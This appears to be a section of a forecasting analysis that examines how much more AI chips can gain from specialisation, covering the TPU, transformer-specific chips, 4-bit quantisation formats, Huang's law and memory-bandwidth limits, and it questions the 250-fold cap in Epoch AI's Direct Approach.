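Google reasonably replied that the P40 was not yet available in early 2015, the year the TPU entered service. The P40 also had smaller transistors (16 nm against 28 nm) and a 250-watt power rating, whereas the TPU used about 40 watts. The P40 could not have been twice as fast as the TPU on every application, because its peak was 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the TPU sustained 86 trillion on CNN0. NVIDIA's advantage must have come from applications on which memory limited the TPU's speed.

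The K80 was a reasonable baseline for judging Google's engineering, but NVIDIA's complaint matters more for a forecast, because the benchmark compared a chip designed for neural networks with one that had no circuits for them. The P40 had 17 times the peak throughput of a K80 die just by adding 8-bit instructions and using newer transistors, without a systolic array.

### Number format and circuit layout

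8-bit arithmetic improved performance about fourfold in several comparisons. Google gained roughly 3.5-fold over floating point when it converted one application to 8 bits on the Intel processor. NVIDIA's newer GPUs ran 8-bit work at four times their 32-bit speed, according to AIwire (2017). The TPU runs at a quarter of its peak speed when both numbers in each multiplication have 16 bits.

Dividing the TPU's average lead of 15.3 by 3.5 leaves 4.4 for everything else, including the grid, the on-chip memory and the quick responses. On a logarithmic scale, the number format accounts for 46% of the gain. For MLP0 we can go one step further, because Google measured it with and without the time limit:

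16.7 ≈ 3.5 (8-bit numbers) × 2.2 (time limit) × 2.2 (layout and everything else).

The split is rough because the figure of 3.5 comes from a single application on a different chip, and because the two causes depend on each other. An 8-bit integer multiplier can take a sixth of the area and energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, and Google could fit 65,536 multipliers on a small die only because the numbers were short. Even so, a factor of about two for layout is far below the hundreds that the cap allows.

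### The Accelerator Wall

Epoch AI's footnote concedes that smaller transistors often explain much of the improvement in accelerators, and cites a study by two Princeton engineers, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*. They define the "chip specialization return" as

specialisation return = measured gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone.

To estimate the denominator, they built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are a chip's process size, its area or transistor count, its clock speed and its power limit. Where a manufacturer doesn't disclose the number of transistors, the model uses

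transistors = 4.99e9 × (area in mm² ÷ process size in nm squared)^0.877,

so a chip with twice the area has 84% more transistors. The power limit then determines how many of them can work at once. For an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm, a limit of 800 watts cuts the expected throughput by about 70%.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to four kinds of chip, including ASICs, which have a fixed purpose, and FPGAs, whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture.

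| Chips and task | Gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| ASICs that decode video | 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games, 65 nm to 16 nm | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| FPGAs running two image-recognition networks | 24-fold and 9-fold | up to 6 |
| ASICs that mine Bitcoin | 510-fold per unit of area | 1.7 |

For Bitcoin miners, better transistors account for a factor of 307 in the 510-fold gain. A return below 1 means designers got less out of each transistor than their predecessors had. Neural networks had the highest return, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute to the field being young. They expected that return to level off too. Some of the FPGA designs also used an algorithm that needs fewer multiplications. The Direct Approach counts such savings as algorithmic progress, so the figure of 6 overstates what hardware contributed.

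In the Bitcoin data, the best mining ASIC did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as an ordinary CPU, but only about 600 times as much as the weakest ASIC. Moving from the CPU to the first dedicated chip therefore gave a gain of about 1,000 times. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that specialisation added only another factor of two after that, and they call the effect of a new platform a "non-recurring boost".

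They attribute the levelling-off to the limited number of ways to build a fixed computation in hardware. A designer can simplify the circuits, as Google did by using 8-bit integers, but a number needs at least one bit. The designer can also split the work among more units, but this requires more transistors and stops helping once every independent operation has its own unit. Finally, the designer can build circuits for particular functions. At the extreme, such a circuit is a table that stores every possible answer, with 65,536 entries for two 8-bit inputs and 4.3 billion for two 16-bit inputs. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, describes Bitcoin mining as so simple a computation that little remained to improve after the first reasonable design.

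The study has gaps in its coverage of AI. Its GPU data cover games and end with Pascal, one generation before NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, so they miss the largest specialisation gain in GPU history. Its projections of future limits assume that transistors stop shrinking at 5 nm, but the industry has since passed that point. For neural networks on FPGAs, Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected a further speed gain of only 2.1 to 3.4 times. This is weak evidence about AI chips in general, because a dedicated chip avoids much of the overhead of an FPGA's rewirable circuits.

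### From these findings to 250

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method supports the first half of Epoch AI's argument. The TPU and the K80 both had 28 nm transistors, so smaller transistors explain none of the TPU's lead. The TPU's die was at most 331 mm², compared with 561 mm² for the K80's, so by Fuchs and Wentzlaff's formula it had at most 63% as many transistors. Its clock ran 1.25 times as fast. Together, transistor count and clock speed would have made it at most about 0.79 times as fast as the K80. It was actually 15.3 times as fast, which implies a specialisation return of at least 19.

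The evidence for the additional factor of ten is much weaker. Epoch AI says that it applies to "similar floating point representations", but the first TPU had no floating-point arithmetic in its grid. Google lists 123 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for TPU v3, which is only 5.3 times the first TPU's peak on 16-bit integers (a quarter of 92 trillion, or 23 trillion), and newer transistors contributed to that increase. TPU v3 also had no lead in peak speed over NVIDIA's V100, which came out a year earlier and reaches about 125 trillion FLOP/s on its tensor cores.

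The V100 caught up by adopting the TPU's main idea. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) says that the TPU and NVIDIA's tensor cores both multiply matrices with a systolic algorithm. The main difference is that the TPU keeps one matrix in place while the other moves through it, whereas both matrices move in a tensor core. NVIDIA's GPUs have also supported 8-bit arithmetic since the Pascal generation.

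The Direct Approach's starting level already reflects GPUs with tensor cores, so it includes the gain from switching from general-purpose to dedicated circuits. To reach 250, designers would have to find gains of that size again in chips that already have the TPU's features. The TPU's lead over the K80 shows that dedicated hardware can bring a 15-fold gain, but it isn't evidence that GPUs can gain that much again.

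One argument for a cap of 250 is that a cap should sit above the most likely outcome. Dedicated chips gave Bitcoin miners a 1,000-fold gain, so a cap of 15 or 20 might prove too low if someone found a better way to build neural networks in silicon. But Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed function of simple bit operations, which CPUs are poorly suited to, whereas GPUs are already well suited to matrix multiplication.

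### Chips for one family of models

The most direct challenge to this reasoning comes from companies that claim large gains over GPUs that already have tensor cores. Etched, an American start-up, is developing a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers, the family of neural networks behind today's language models. In 2024 the company claimed that a server with eight Sohus would process more than 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second with a Llama model of 70 billion weights. It gave a figure of 23,000 for a server with eight H100s, which implies a 22-fold gain. If the gain is real, the jump can repeat, and 22-fold would cover more than half the distance to 250 on a logarithmic scale.

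Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 1.4e11, so the H100s in the comparison achieve 4e14 FLOP/s each, about 20% of their 8-bit peak, and each Sohu would achieve 8.75e15. Etched also claimed utilisation above 90%. If so, a Sohu's peak is 4.9 times that of an H100, and the remaining factor of 4.4 comes from better utilisation. Neither is impossible, but Etched supplied the figures without an independent test, and 90% utilisation is well above anything in the training runs that Epoch AI surveyed.

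Etched's case for a higher peak starts from the small share of a GPU that does the multiplying. An H100's tensor cores contain about 270,000 multiply-and-add circuits. At 10,000 transistors each, Etched's estimate, they use about 3% of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Google gave its grid a quarter of the first TPU's die. This comparison allows a rough ceiling for gains over an H100 running 16-bit arithmetic:

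- Cutting numbers from 16 bits to 4 gives about a factor of 4.
- Raising utilisation from 35% to 100% gives 2.9.
- Raising the multipliers' share of the chip from 3.4% to 25% gives 7.4.

The three gains multiply to 86, which is within Epoch AI's range of 10 to 100 and about a third of the cap of 250. Designers are unlikely to get all three in full, since more multipliers need more power and more data. The first TPU devoted a quarter of its die to multipliers, but only 23% of them did useful work. A forecaster could defend a ceiling of 100 for training chips on these grounds, but 250 would require a further source of improvement that nobody has identified.

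Restricting a chip to one family of models also makes its value depend on that family staying in use. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that hardware built for a narrow purpose is faster but hard to change once it is in use. In 2016, MLPs and LSTMs made up 90% of the TPU's workload. Google researchers introduced the transformer a year later, and it soon displaced LSTMs in language tasks. A chip that could run only LSTMs would have lost most of its value within a few years. The TPU could multiply any matrices, so it didn't depend on one model design.

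### One model fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further and builds the weights of a single model into the chip's wiring. Its first product, presented in February 2026, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the fastest alternative, with hardware that costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The company put the model online as a chatbot, which let outsiders time its answers but not check the hardware's cost or power use.

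Multiplying the factors of ten and twenty doesn't show that Taalas has already come close to 250, because one of them measures speed per user rather than total output. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip does the equivalent of 2.7e14 FLOP/s for one user, only 28% of an H100's 16-bit peak. An H100 serving one user is far slower, at about 210 tokens per second, because it has to fetch all 16 billion bytes of weights from memory for every token. But it can recover much of the lost output by using each fetched weight for many users at once. Comparing the two chips by computation per dollar requires each chip's price and its total output across all users.

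The fixed weights also shorten a chip's useful life. Taalas lets customers make small adjustments to the model, but they can't replace it with a better one. If demand for the model lasts one year instead of the three in the earlier H100 example, a 20-fold saving in hardware cost shrinks to less than sevenfold. Taalas also stores most weights in very few bits, which it admits makes the answers somewhat worse than the same model's on a GPU.

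The Direct Approach uses FLOP per dollar to estimate training compute, so none of this saving applies to it directly. Training changes a model's weights, which a chip with fixed weights cannot do. At most, such a chip could generate text for training another model.

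## Quantisation: from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic

Quantisation, the use of fewer bits for each number, accounts for the largest jumps in peak chip speed since 2022. NVIDIA's Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 269 times as fast as it does FP32 arithmetic outside its tensor cores, which exceeds the 250-fold cap that the Direct Approach sets on gains from hardware specialisation. Developers have so far turned little of this speed into faster training, and one recent 4-bit run was only about 20% faster than 16-bit training. Estimates of the gain remaining under the cap therefore range from none to more than 100-fold.

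### Why fewer bits cost less

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. The circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds up the results, so multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about n² small steps. Halving the number of bits cuts the work to a quarter. Addition takes only about n steps. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, listed the costs for circuits on an old 45 nm process:

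| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 8-bit integers | 0.2 | 282 |
| Multiply 32-bit integers | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| Multiply FP16 numbers | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| Multiply FP32 numbers | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Add FP32 numbers | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |

Multiplying 32-bit integers takes 15.5 times the energy and 12.4 times the area of multiplying 8-bit integers, close to the factor of 16 expected if both grow with the square of the number of bits. A floating-point multiplier multiplies the significands (the numbers' digits) and adds the exponents. The significand has 24 bits in FP32 and 11 in FP16, so the same rule gives a factor of (24 ÷ 11)², or 4.8. In measurements, FP32 multiplication takes 4.7 times the area and 3.4 times the energy of FP16 multiplication.

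Chips usually gain less than this, because halving the bits only doubles their speed. Slides on the ACM website list the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats, 624 trillion with 8-bit integers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit ones. Speed times bit width, which US export rules call TPP, therefore stays constant. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits, and in Dally's list even a small memory read takes more energy than any of the multiplications. If a tensor core takes in the same number of bits in every clock cycle, it receives twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Tensor cores also add up the products in FP32 whatever the input format.

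Halving the number of bits normally doubles a chip's speed, but designers can gain more if they use the saved area for extra low-precision multipliers. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the B300's 4-bit speed as three times its 8-bit speed and six times its 16-bit (BF16) speed. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training, which is 8.75 times the chip's BF16 speed, compared with the factor of four normally expected from two halvings.

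### Sharing a scale among 16 numbers

A 4-bit floating-point number (FP4) has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the negatives of these. To fit real data into so few values, software divides the data by a scale, rounds the results and stores the scale alongside them:

scale = largest magnitude ÷ 6

stored value = the FP4 number nearest to (original ÷ scale)

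recovered value = stored value × scale

Accuracy depends on how many numbers share a scale. If a whole table of weights shares one scale, a single large weight makes the steps too coarse for the others. Block-scaled formats therefore give each small block its own scale. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and scales that are powers of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale as an 8-bit floating-point number, plus one FP32 scale for the whole table.

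Suppose that a block contains the four weights below, along with smaller ones, and that the largest weight elsewhere in the table is 12.

| Original weight | One scale for the table | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2 | 0.25 | 0.134 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.40 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Total error | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The ideal scale for this block is 0.80 ÷ 6, or 0.133. The nearest scales MXFP4 allows are 0.125, which is too small to reach 0.80, and 0.25, which leaves the stored values 4 and 6 unused in this block. NVFP4 can get much closer. It first multiplies the ideal scale by 6 × 448 ÷ 12 = 224, where 448 is the largest number its 8-bit scale can hold. The result, 29.9, rounds to 30, and dividing by 224 gives a scale of 0.134.

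NVFP4 also stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit to each, so it uses 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4 uses 4.25. Four-bit formats would not be usable without finer scaling. Dally told The Next Platform that accuracy drops steeply if a developer simply replaces an 8-bit format with a 4-bit one.

### Huang's law and the thousandfold gain

Huang's law comes from a 2018 keynote in which Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA's GPUs had accelerated simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's law, the historical improvement of ordinary chips. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces how the press then named the trend after him. A 25-fold gain in five years is 0.28 orders of magnitude a year, and Epoch AI lists it as a doubling every 1.08 years.

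NVIDIA later applied the name to AI. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* claims a 1,000-fold gain in the speed of a single GPU at AI inference over a decade, or 0.30 OOM a year. Dally's chart of this gain starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion. A year later, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended it to the B200 at 20,000 trillion. He divided both gains into factors:

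| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in place of one | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

"Complex instructions" are mainly tensor-core instructions. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands, however much arithmetic the instruction does. A single multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. One tensor-core instruction does 128 operations with 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the overhead on current GPUs at 11%. Removing all of it would cut energy use by only a tenth, so this source of improvement is nearly used up.

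The factor of 16 for number format is debatable. Dally explained it with the square rule for multiplication energy, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reprinted by StatNano (2023). Under that rule, each of the two halvings from 32 bits to 8 brings a factor of four. But on most chips each halving only doubles the speed. The Next Platform attributes a factor of 4 to shorter formats and 100 to architecture, which gives the same total. The published factors also don't quite fit Dally's 2026 explanation. He said that the step from 8 bits to 4 brought "almost 4x" as well, which would make the factor for number format nearly 64 instead of 32.

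Speeds in each format provide a split that a forecaster can use more easily. The H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 outside its tensor cores, 17 times the K20X. The total gain is then

17 (general-purpose FP32) × 15 (16-bit tensor cores) × 2 (8-bit numbers) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 1,000.

The factor of 17 over a decade is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, almost the same as the trend in speed across the 470 graphics cards. The other three factors multiply to 60. The Direct Approach counts all three as specialisation, so a forecast based on Huang's law already includes specialisation and needs no separate allowance for it.

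Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for mixing number formats, and find that its estimate of progress is nearly double their own. Dally's chart also mixes formats. Its axis shows 8-bit integer operations, but its first point is an FP32 speed and its last is an FP4 speed that assumes sparsity. The chart fairly records what NVIDIA's engineers achieved, but it cannot support an extrapolation, because numbers shrank from 32 bits to 4 between the K20X and the B200, and a second eightfold reduction would leave half a bit per number.

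### What 4-bit training costs in quality

Rounding adds errors to every calculation, and a model trained with them usually ends with a higher loss, its average error in predicting text. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) proposed a formula for this increase that treats low-precision training as if it made the model smaller, reducing its "effective parameter count". They also found that quantising a model after training raises its loss more if it was trained on more data, and that eventually additional training data makes the quantised model worse.

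*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that this formula's predictions deviate widely from actual results at low precision, and proposes a new formula that accounts for exponent bits, fraction bits and block size. A test by NVIDIA shows that the number of bits alone doesn't determine training loss. NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens in BF16 and in two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The training loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

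Developers have since used 4-bit arithmetic to train much larger models, including NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several training recipes at medium scale, and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model with unusually few exceptions to 4-bit arithmetic.

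| Model | Weights (active per token) | Tokens in 4-bit training | Extra loss | Final layers in higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2025 test model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | below 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end (against FP8) | last 8 of 62 blocks, plus the first 2 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | below 1.2% | last 15% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | below 0.81% | last 15% |
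| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | – | last 15% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | below 0.4% | last 15% |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | 4 billion | 4.5 trillion | – | none |

4-bit training seems to raise the loss less in larger models, but the result for Nemotron 3 Ultra is weaker evidence than the others. NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16 for another 74 billion tokens and compared the losses, rather than training a second model in BF16 from the start. The copies had already done most of their learning in 4 bits, so the comparison may miss some of the damage. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training also became unstable late in the run. Switching to BF16 did not help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't the main cause.

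Small differences in loss matter because removing them takes extra training. If removing each percentage point takes 36% more tokens, as in the MXFP4 comparison, then removing a gap of 0.3% takes about 10% more and a gap of 1.5% about 60% more. The 36% figure comes from one 8-billion-weight model, and it could be higher for models already trained on 20 trillion tokens, since more data improves them more slowly.

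The difference is smaller on tests of ability. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. On coding, it averaged 56.7% compared with 59.5%, a gap NVIDIA attributes to noise in the evaluation. NVIDIA sells the 4-bit hardware and supplied most of this evidence, so a large independent run would be stronger evidence than another by NVIDIA.

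### Which calculations stay at higher precision

"4-bit training" describes only part of the arithmetic. Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications: one to compute its output, one to pass the error back to the layer before it, and one to work out how its own weights should change. NVIDIA does all three in NVFP4 in most layers, with three safeguards:

- Stochastic rounding, which NVIDIA applies to the error signals, rounds up or down at random. For example, 2.3 becomes 3 in 30% of cases and 2 in the rest, so the average stays at 2.3.
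- A Hadamard transform mixes neighbouring numbers so that one very large value spreads over the block. In a block of four, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The same transform on the other matrix cancels the effect in the final product.
- Square blocks of 16 by 16 weights give the forward and backward calculations the same rounded weights. Separate row and column blocks would produce two slightly different versions of each weight.

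NVIDIA's recipe uses FP32 for the numbers that accumulate small changes: the master copy of the weights, the accumulated gradients (the suggested changes to the weights) and the optimiser's records. Normalisation and the core of the attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones, stay in BF16 or FP32. In Nemotron 3 Super, the attention layers' weight matrices and the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) also use BF16. Another group of layers uses 8 bits, because 4-bit arithmetic turned too many of its values into zero in smaller-scale tests.

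Rounding to zero also affects the gradients. By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7% of its weights had gradients of exactly zero. In a smaller model, NVFP4 training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens, but switching back to BF16 restored the normal level. A weight whose gradient stays at zero has largely stopped learning, which resembles the loss of effective parameters that Kumar and colleagues proposed.

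The final layers cause the most problems in 4-bit training. When Agrusa and colleagues ran every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in 4 bits, their best recipe became unstable after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of layers in BF16 prevented this. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion weights, reports that adding a correction for large values cut the loss gap from 0.94% to 0.59%. Most of this gain disappeared without special treatment of the last four layers.

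*Dory1.0-4B* is the exception. Its developers trained it on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without keeping the first or last layers in higher precision. Its design keeps internal values normalised, which may prevent the large outliers that FP4 handles badly. The developers switched to BF16 for the remaining 1.5 trillion tokens, while they were lowering the learning rate. NVIDIA's 2025 paper recommends this switch for closing the loss gap.

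Short experiments can't show which recipe is best. Agrusa and colleagues report that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking stabilised only well after 150 billion tokens.

Inference is less demanding than training because it needs only the forward calculation. NVIDIA publishes 4-bit versions of both Nemotron models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 4-bit weights but 8-bit activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers). Dally argues that 4 bits can be almost as accurate as 6 if the range of each scale is chosen well and a few outliers are ignored. His evidence is the rounding error on typical weights, which is easier to keep low than the error in a long chain of generated text.

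### From peak speed to training speed

The developers of *Dory1.0-4B* measured a speed-up of about 20% over BF16 for the whole training process, even though NVFP4 multiplications can run four to six times as fast on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The overall gain depends on how much of the running time the faster part took before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s),

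where f is the share of BF16 running time that moves to 4 bits and s is how much faster that share becomes. With s between 4 and 6, a speed-up of 1.2 corresponds to an f of only 20 to 22%.

The true share of time spent on these multiplications was probably larger, because converting the numbers takes time too. For example, to set the scale for a whole table, the chip has to read the table once before it can start rounding. Calculations that remain in 16 or 32 bits take as long as before, as does communication between chips. Larger models spend a larger share of their time on big matrix multiplications, so they should gain more than a model with 4 billion weights.

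Exempting the final layers limits the gain even under ideal conditions. Suppose matrix multiplication takes all of the running time and 15% of it stays in BF16, so f is 0.85. The largest possible speed-up over BF16 is then 2.8 on a B200, 3.4 on a B300 and 4.0 on Rubin. Running the exempt layers in 8 bits would raise these limits somewhat.

The loss gap reduces the benefit further. A developer who processes tokens 20% faster but needs 10% more of them to reach the same loss gets a net speedup of only about 9%.

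### How much of the 250-fold cap is spent

Peak speeds are one measure of how much specialisation has already contributed. The table compares the speed of each chip's fastest short number format with its FP32 speed outside the tensor cores, using dense speeds in trillions of operations per second. The B300's 4-bit speed is six times a BF16 speed of about 2,250 trillion, which is roughly the B200's BF16 speed.

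| Chip | FP32 | BF16 | Fastest short format | BF16 ÷ FP32 | Fastest ÷ FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 1,248 (4-bit integers) | 16 | 64 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 15 | 30 |
| B300 (2025) | 75 | 2,250 | 13,500 (FP4) | 30 | 180 |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 31 | 269 |

The figure in the last column is lower for the H100 than for the A100 because NVIDIA dropped support for 4-bit integers, which developers had used only for inference, if at all. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists a 4-bit inference speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second, which would raise the ratio to 385, but this speed relies on compressing data inside the chip.

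If the cap measures specialisation relative to FP32, Rubin has already passed it. But the ratio of 4-bit to FP32 speed overstates progress in 4-bit arithmetic, because it also rises when FP32 lags. If Rubin's FP32 speed had grown since the H100 as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu projected, it would be about 188 trillion FLOP/s and the ratio would be 187. Even at that ratio, three-quarters of the cap would be used up, so forecasters who interpret the cap this way should not add another large gain.

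The equations of the Direct Approach imply instead that only gains since 2022 count. Rubin's 4-bit peak is 35 times the H100's BF16 peak. Dividing this ratio by the 2.8-fold growth in the projected baseline gives a specialisation gain of 13. Starting from the H100's FP8 peak gives 6.3, but that format was new in 2022 and few developers trained in it yet.

| Measure of specialisation | Gain so far | Left under a cap of 250 |
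|---|---|---|
| Rubin's 4-bit peak relative to its FP32 peak | 269 | none |
| 4-bit peak relative to BF16 in 2022 | 13 | 20 |
| 4-bit peak relative to FP8 in 2022 | 6.3 | 40 |
| BF16 peak relative to BF16 in 2022, plus a 20% speed-up from 4 bits | 1.7 | 140 |

The model's median run has a gain from specialisation of 2.5 by 2026. Actual specialisation has grown much faster than this when measured by peak speeds, but more slowly when measured by the training speed-up in *Dory1.0-4B*. Rubin needs a further factor of 1.7 to match the median run. That is well below the ideal limit of 4.0 for 4-bit training, so large training runs could reach it, but the public evidence doesn't show that they have.

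A forecast of training computation should count gains from 2022 and use realised speeds, because the multiplier starts in 2022 and realised speeds reflect what developers get for their money. The TPU evidence for the cap instead supports a limit on gains measured relative to FP32, so a cap of 250 is too high for gains counted from 2022.

### What is left below 4 bits

Dally expects formats to shrink further, although Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt they can. In his 2026 talk, Dally said NVIDIA could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives common values shorter codes, can bring the average below one bit per number. He also said the next step would be harder than the earlier ones.

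If speed kept doubling with each halving of bit width, 2-bit numbers would add a factor of two over 4-bit, and 1-bit numbers a factor of four. A factor of four would raise the 13-fold gain since 2022 to about 50-fold, a fifth of the cap. Arithmetic coding saves memory and data movement, but it doesn't speed up the multiplication itself, because a chip has to decode the numbers first.

The square rule also yields smaller savings from here on, because the multiplier now uses only a small part of the energy. On Dally's 45 nm figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules, so a 4-bit one would take about 0.05. Adding two FP32 numbers takes 0.9 picojoules, 18 times as much as the 4-bit multiplication. Chips can first add several short products with circuits that use less energy, but they still have to keep a running total with enough digits. In an experimental NVIDIA accelerator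 that Dally described, arithmetic took 47% of the energy. Even if arithmetic used no energy, that chip would do slightly less than twice as much work per joule, unless it also moved less data.

Training speed would rise even less than peak throughput. If 15% of the work on Rubin had to stay in BF16, moving the rest from 4 bits to 2 would raise the ideal speed-up from 4.0 to 5.0. In most published tests, training at 4 bits already fails unless some of the work stays at higher precision, and a 2-bit format would probably need more such exceptions. Logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent, are another possibility. Dally estimates a worst-case rounding error of 9% for a 4-bit logarithmic format, compared with 13% for a 4-bit floating-point one. Multiplying logarithmic numbers requires only a simple addition of their exponents, but adding them is hard to do efficiently.

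Given these limits, shorter formats can probably raise peak speed by a factor of two to four. For training, most of the remaining gain would come from using the 4-bit circuits that chips already have.

### Hardware or algorithms?

Quantisation requires both a chip with circuits for low-precision numbers and a training method that tolerates the rounding. The H100 has no 4-bit tensor arithmetic, so even the best NVFP4 recipe would not speed up its multiplications. The B300 supports 4-bit arithmetic, but Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model became unstable when they used 4 bits everywhere. Forecasters can by convention attribute the whole gain to either the hardware or the training method, as long as they do so consistently.

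The Direct Approach counts quantisation under hardware, which avoids double counting as long as the algorithm term counts operations. That term must also include the loss of quality, because a 4-bit operation is cheaper but slightly less useful. Closing a loss gap of 0.3% takes about 10% more tokens at the exchange rate above, so the forecaster should divide effective computation by 1.1. Later improvements to the recipe reduce this penalty and belong under algorithms, because they need no new chip. Agrusa and colleagues' recipe lowered the loss gap by 0.36 percentage points for the 30-billion-weight model, equivalent to roughly 12% more tokens.

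Published speed comparisons often mix gains from model design with gains from number format. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Super generates text up to 7.5 times as fast as Qwen3.5-122B, a model of similar size, but it ran Qwen in BF16. The lead over GPT-OSS-120B, which has 4-bit weights, is at most 2.2-fold. Treating the 7.5-fold lead as progress in model design, while separately attributing a gain to the chip's 4-bit arithmetic, may count the effect of the format twice. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA ran all the models in NVFP4, so its lead of up to 5.9-fold comes from model design and the software that runs the model.

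## Memory bandwidth and the gains from using memory better

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak speed, but the chip can reach that speed only if its memory delivers data fast enough. When an H100 generates text for one user with a model of 70 billion weights, it spends almost all its time waiting for data and reaches about 0.3% of its peak speed. Serving many users at once and storing less data can raise the same chip's output more than 100-fold. In training, chips already reach about 40% of their peak, so better use of memory can raise output at most 2.5-fold. A forecast that assumes the same gain from memory for text generation and training will be badly wrong about one of them.

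### The roofline model

The roofline model gives the shortest time in which a chip can finish a task:

time ≥ the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Only the larger term counts, because a chip can fetch the data for one step while it computes another. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, define arithmetic intensity as the number of operations a task performs per byte it loads from memory. The highest speed the chip can reach is then

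achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

A plot of this speed against intensity slopes upward and then levels off at the peak, like the outline of a roof. Engineers call tasks on the slope memory-bound and tasks on the flat part compute-bound.

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token requires every weight (except in mixture-of-experts models). In 8 bits, 70 billion weights take up 70 billion bytes, which just fit into the H100's 80 billion bytes of memory. For one token,

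memory time = 70e9 ÷ 3.35e12 ≈ 21 milliseconds

arithmetic time = 2 × 70e9 ÷ 1.979e15 ≈ 0.07 milliseconds.

The chip therefore produces at most 48 tokens per second and uses 0.3% of its 8-bit peak. A chip with ten times the peak and the same memory bandwidth would produce no more tokens per second. The arithmetic intensity is 2 operations per byte, whereas the H100 needs 591 to use its tensor cores fully in 8-bit arithmetic.

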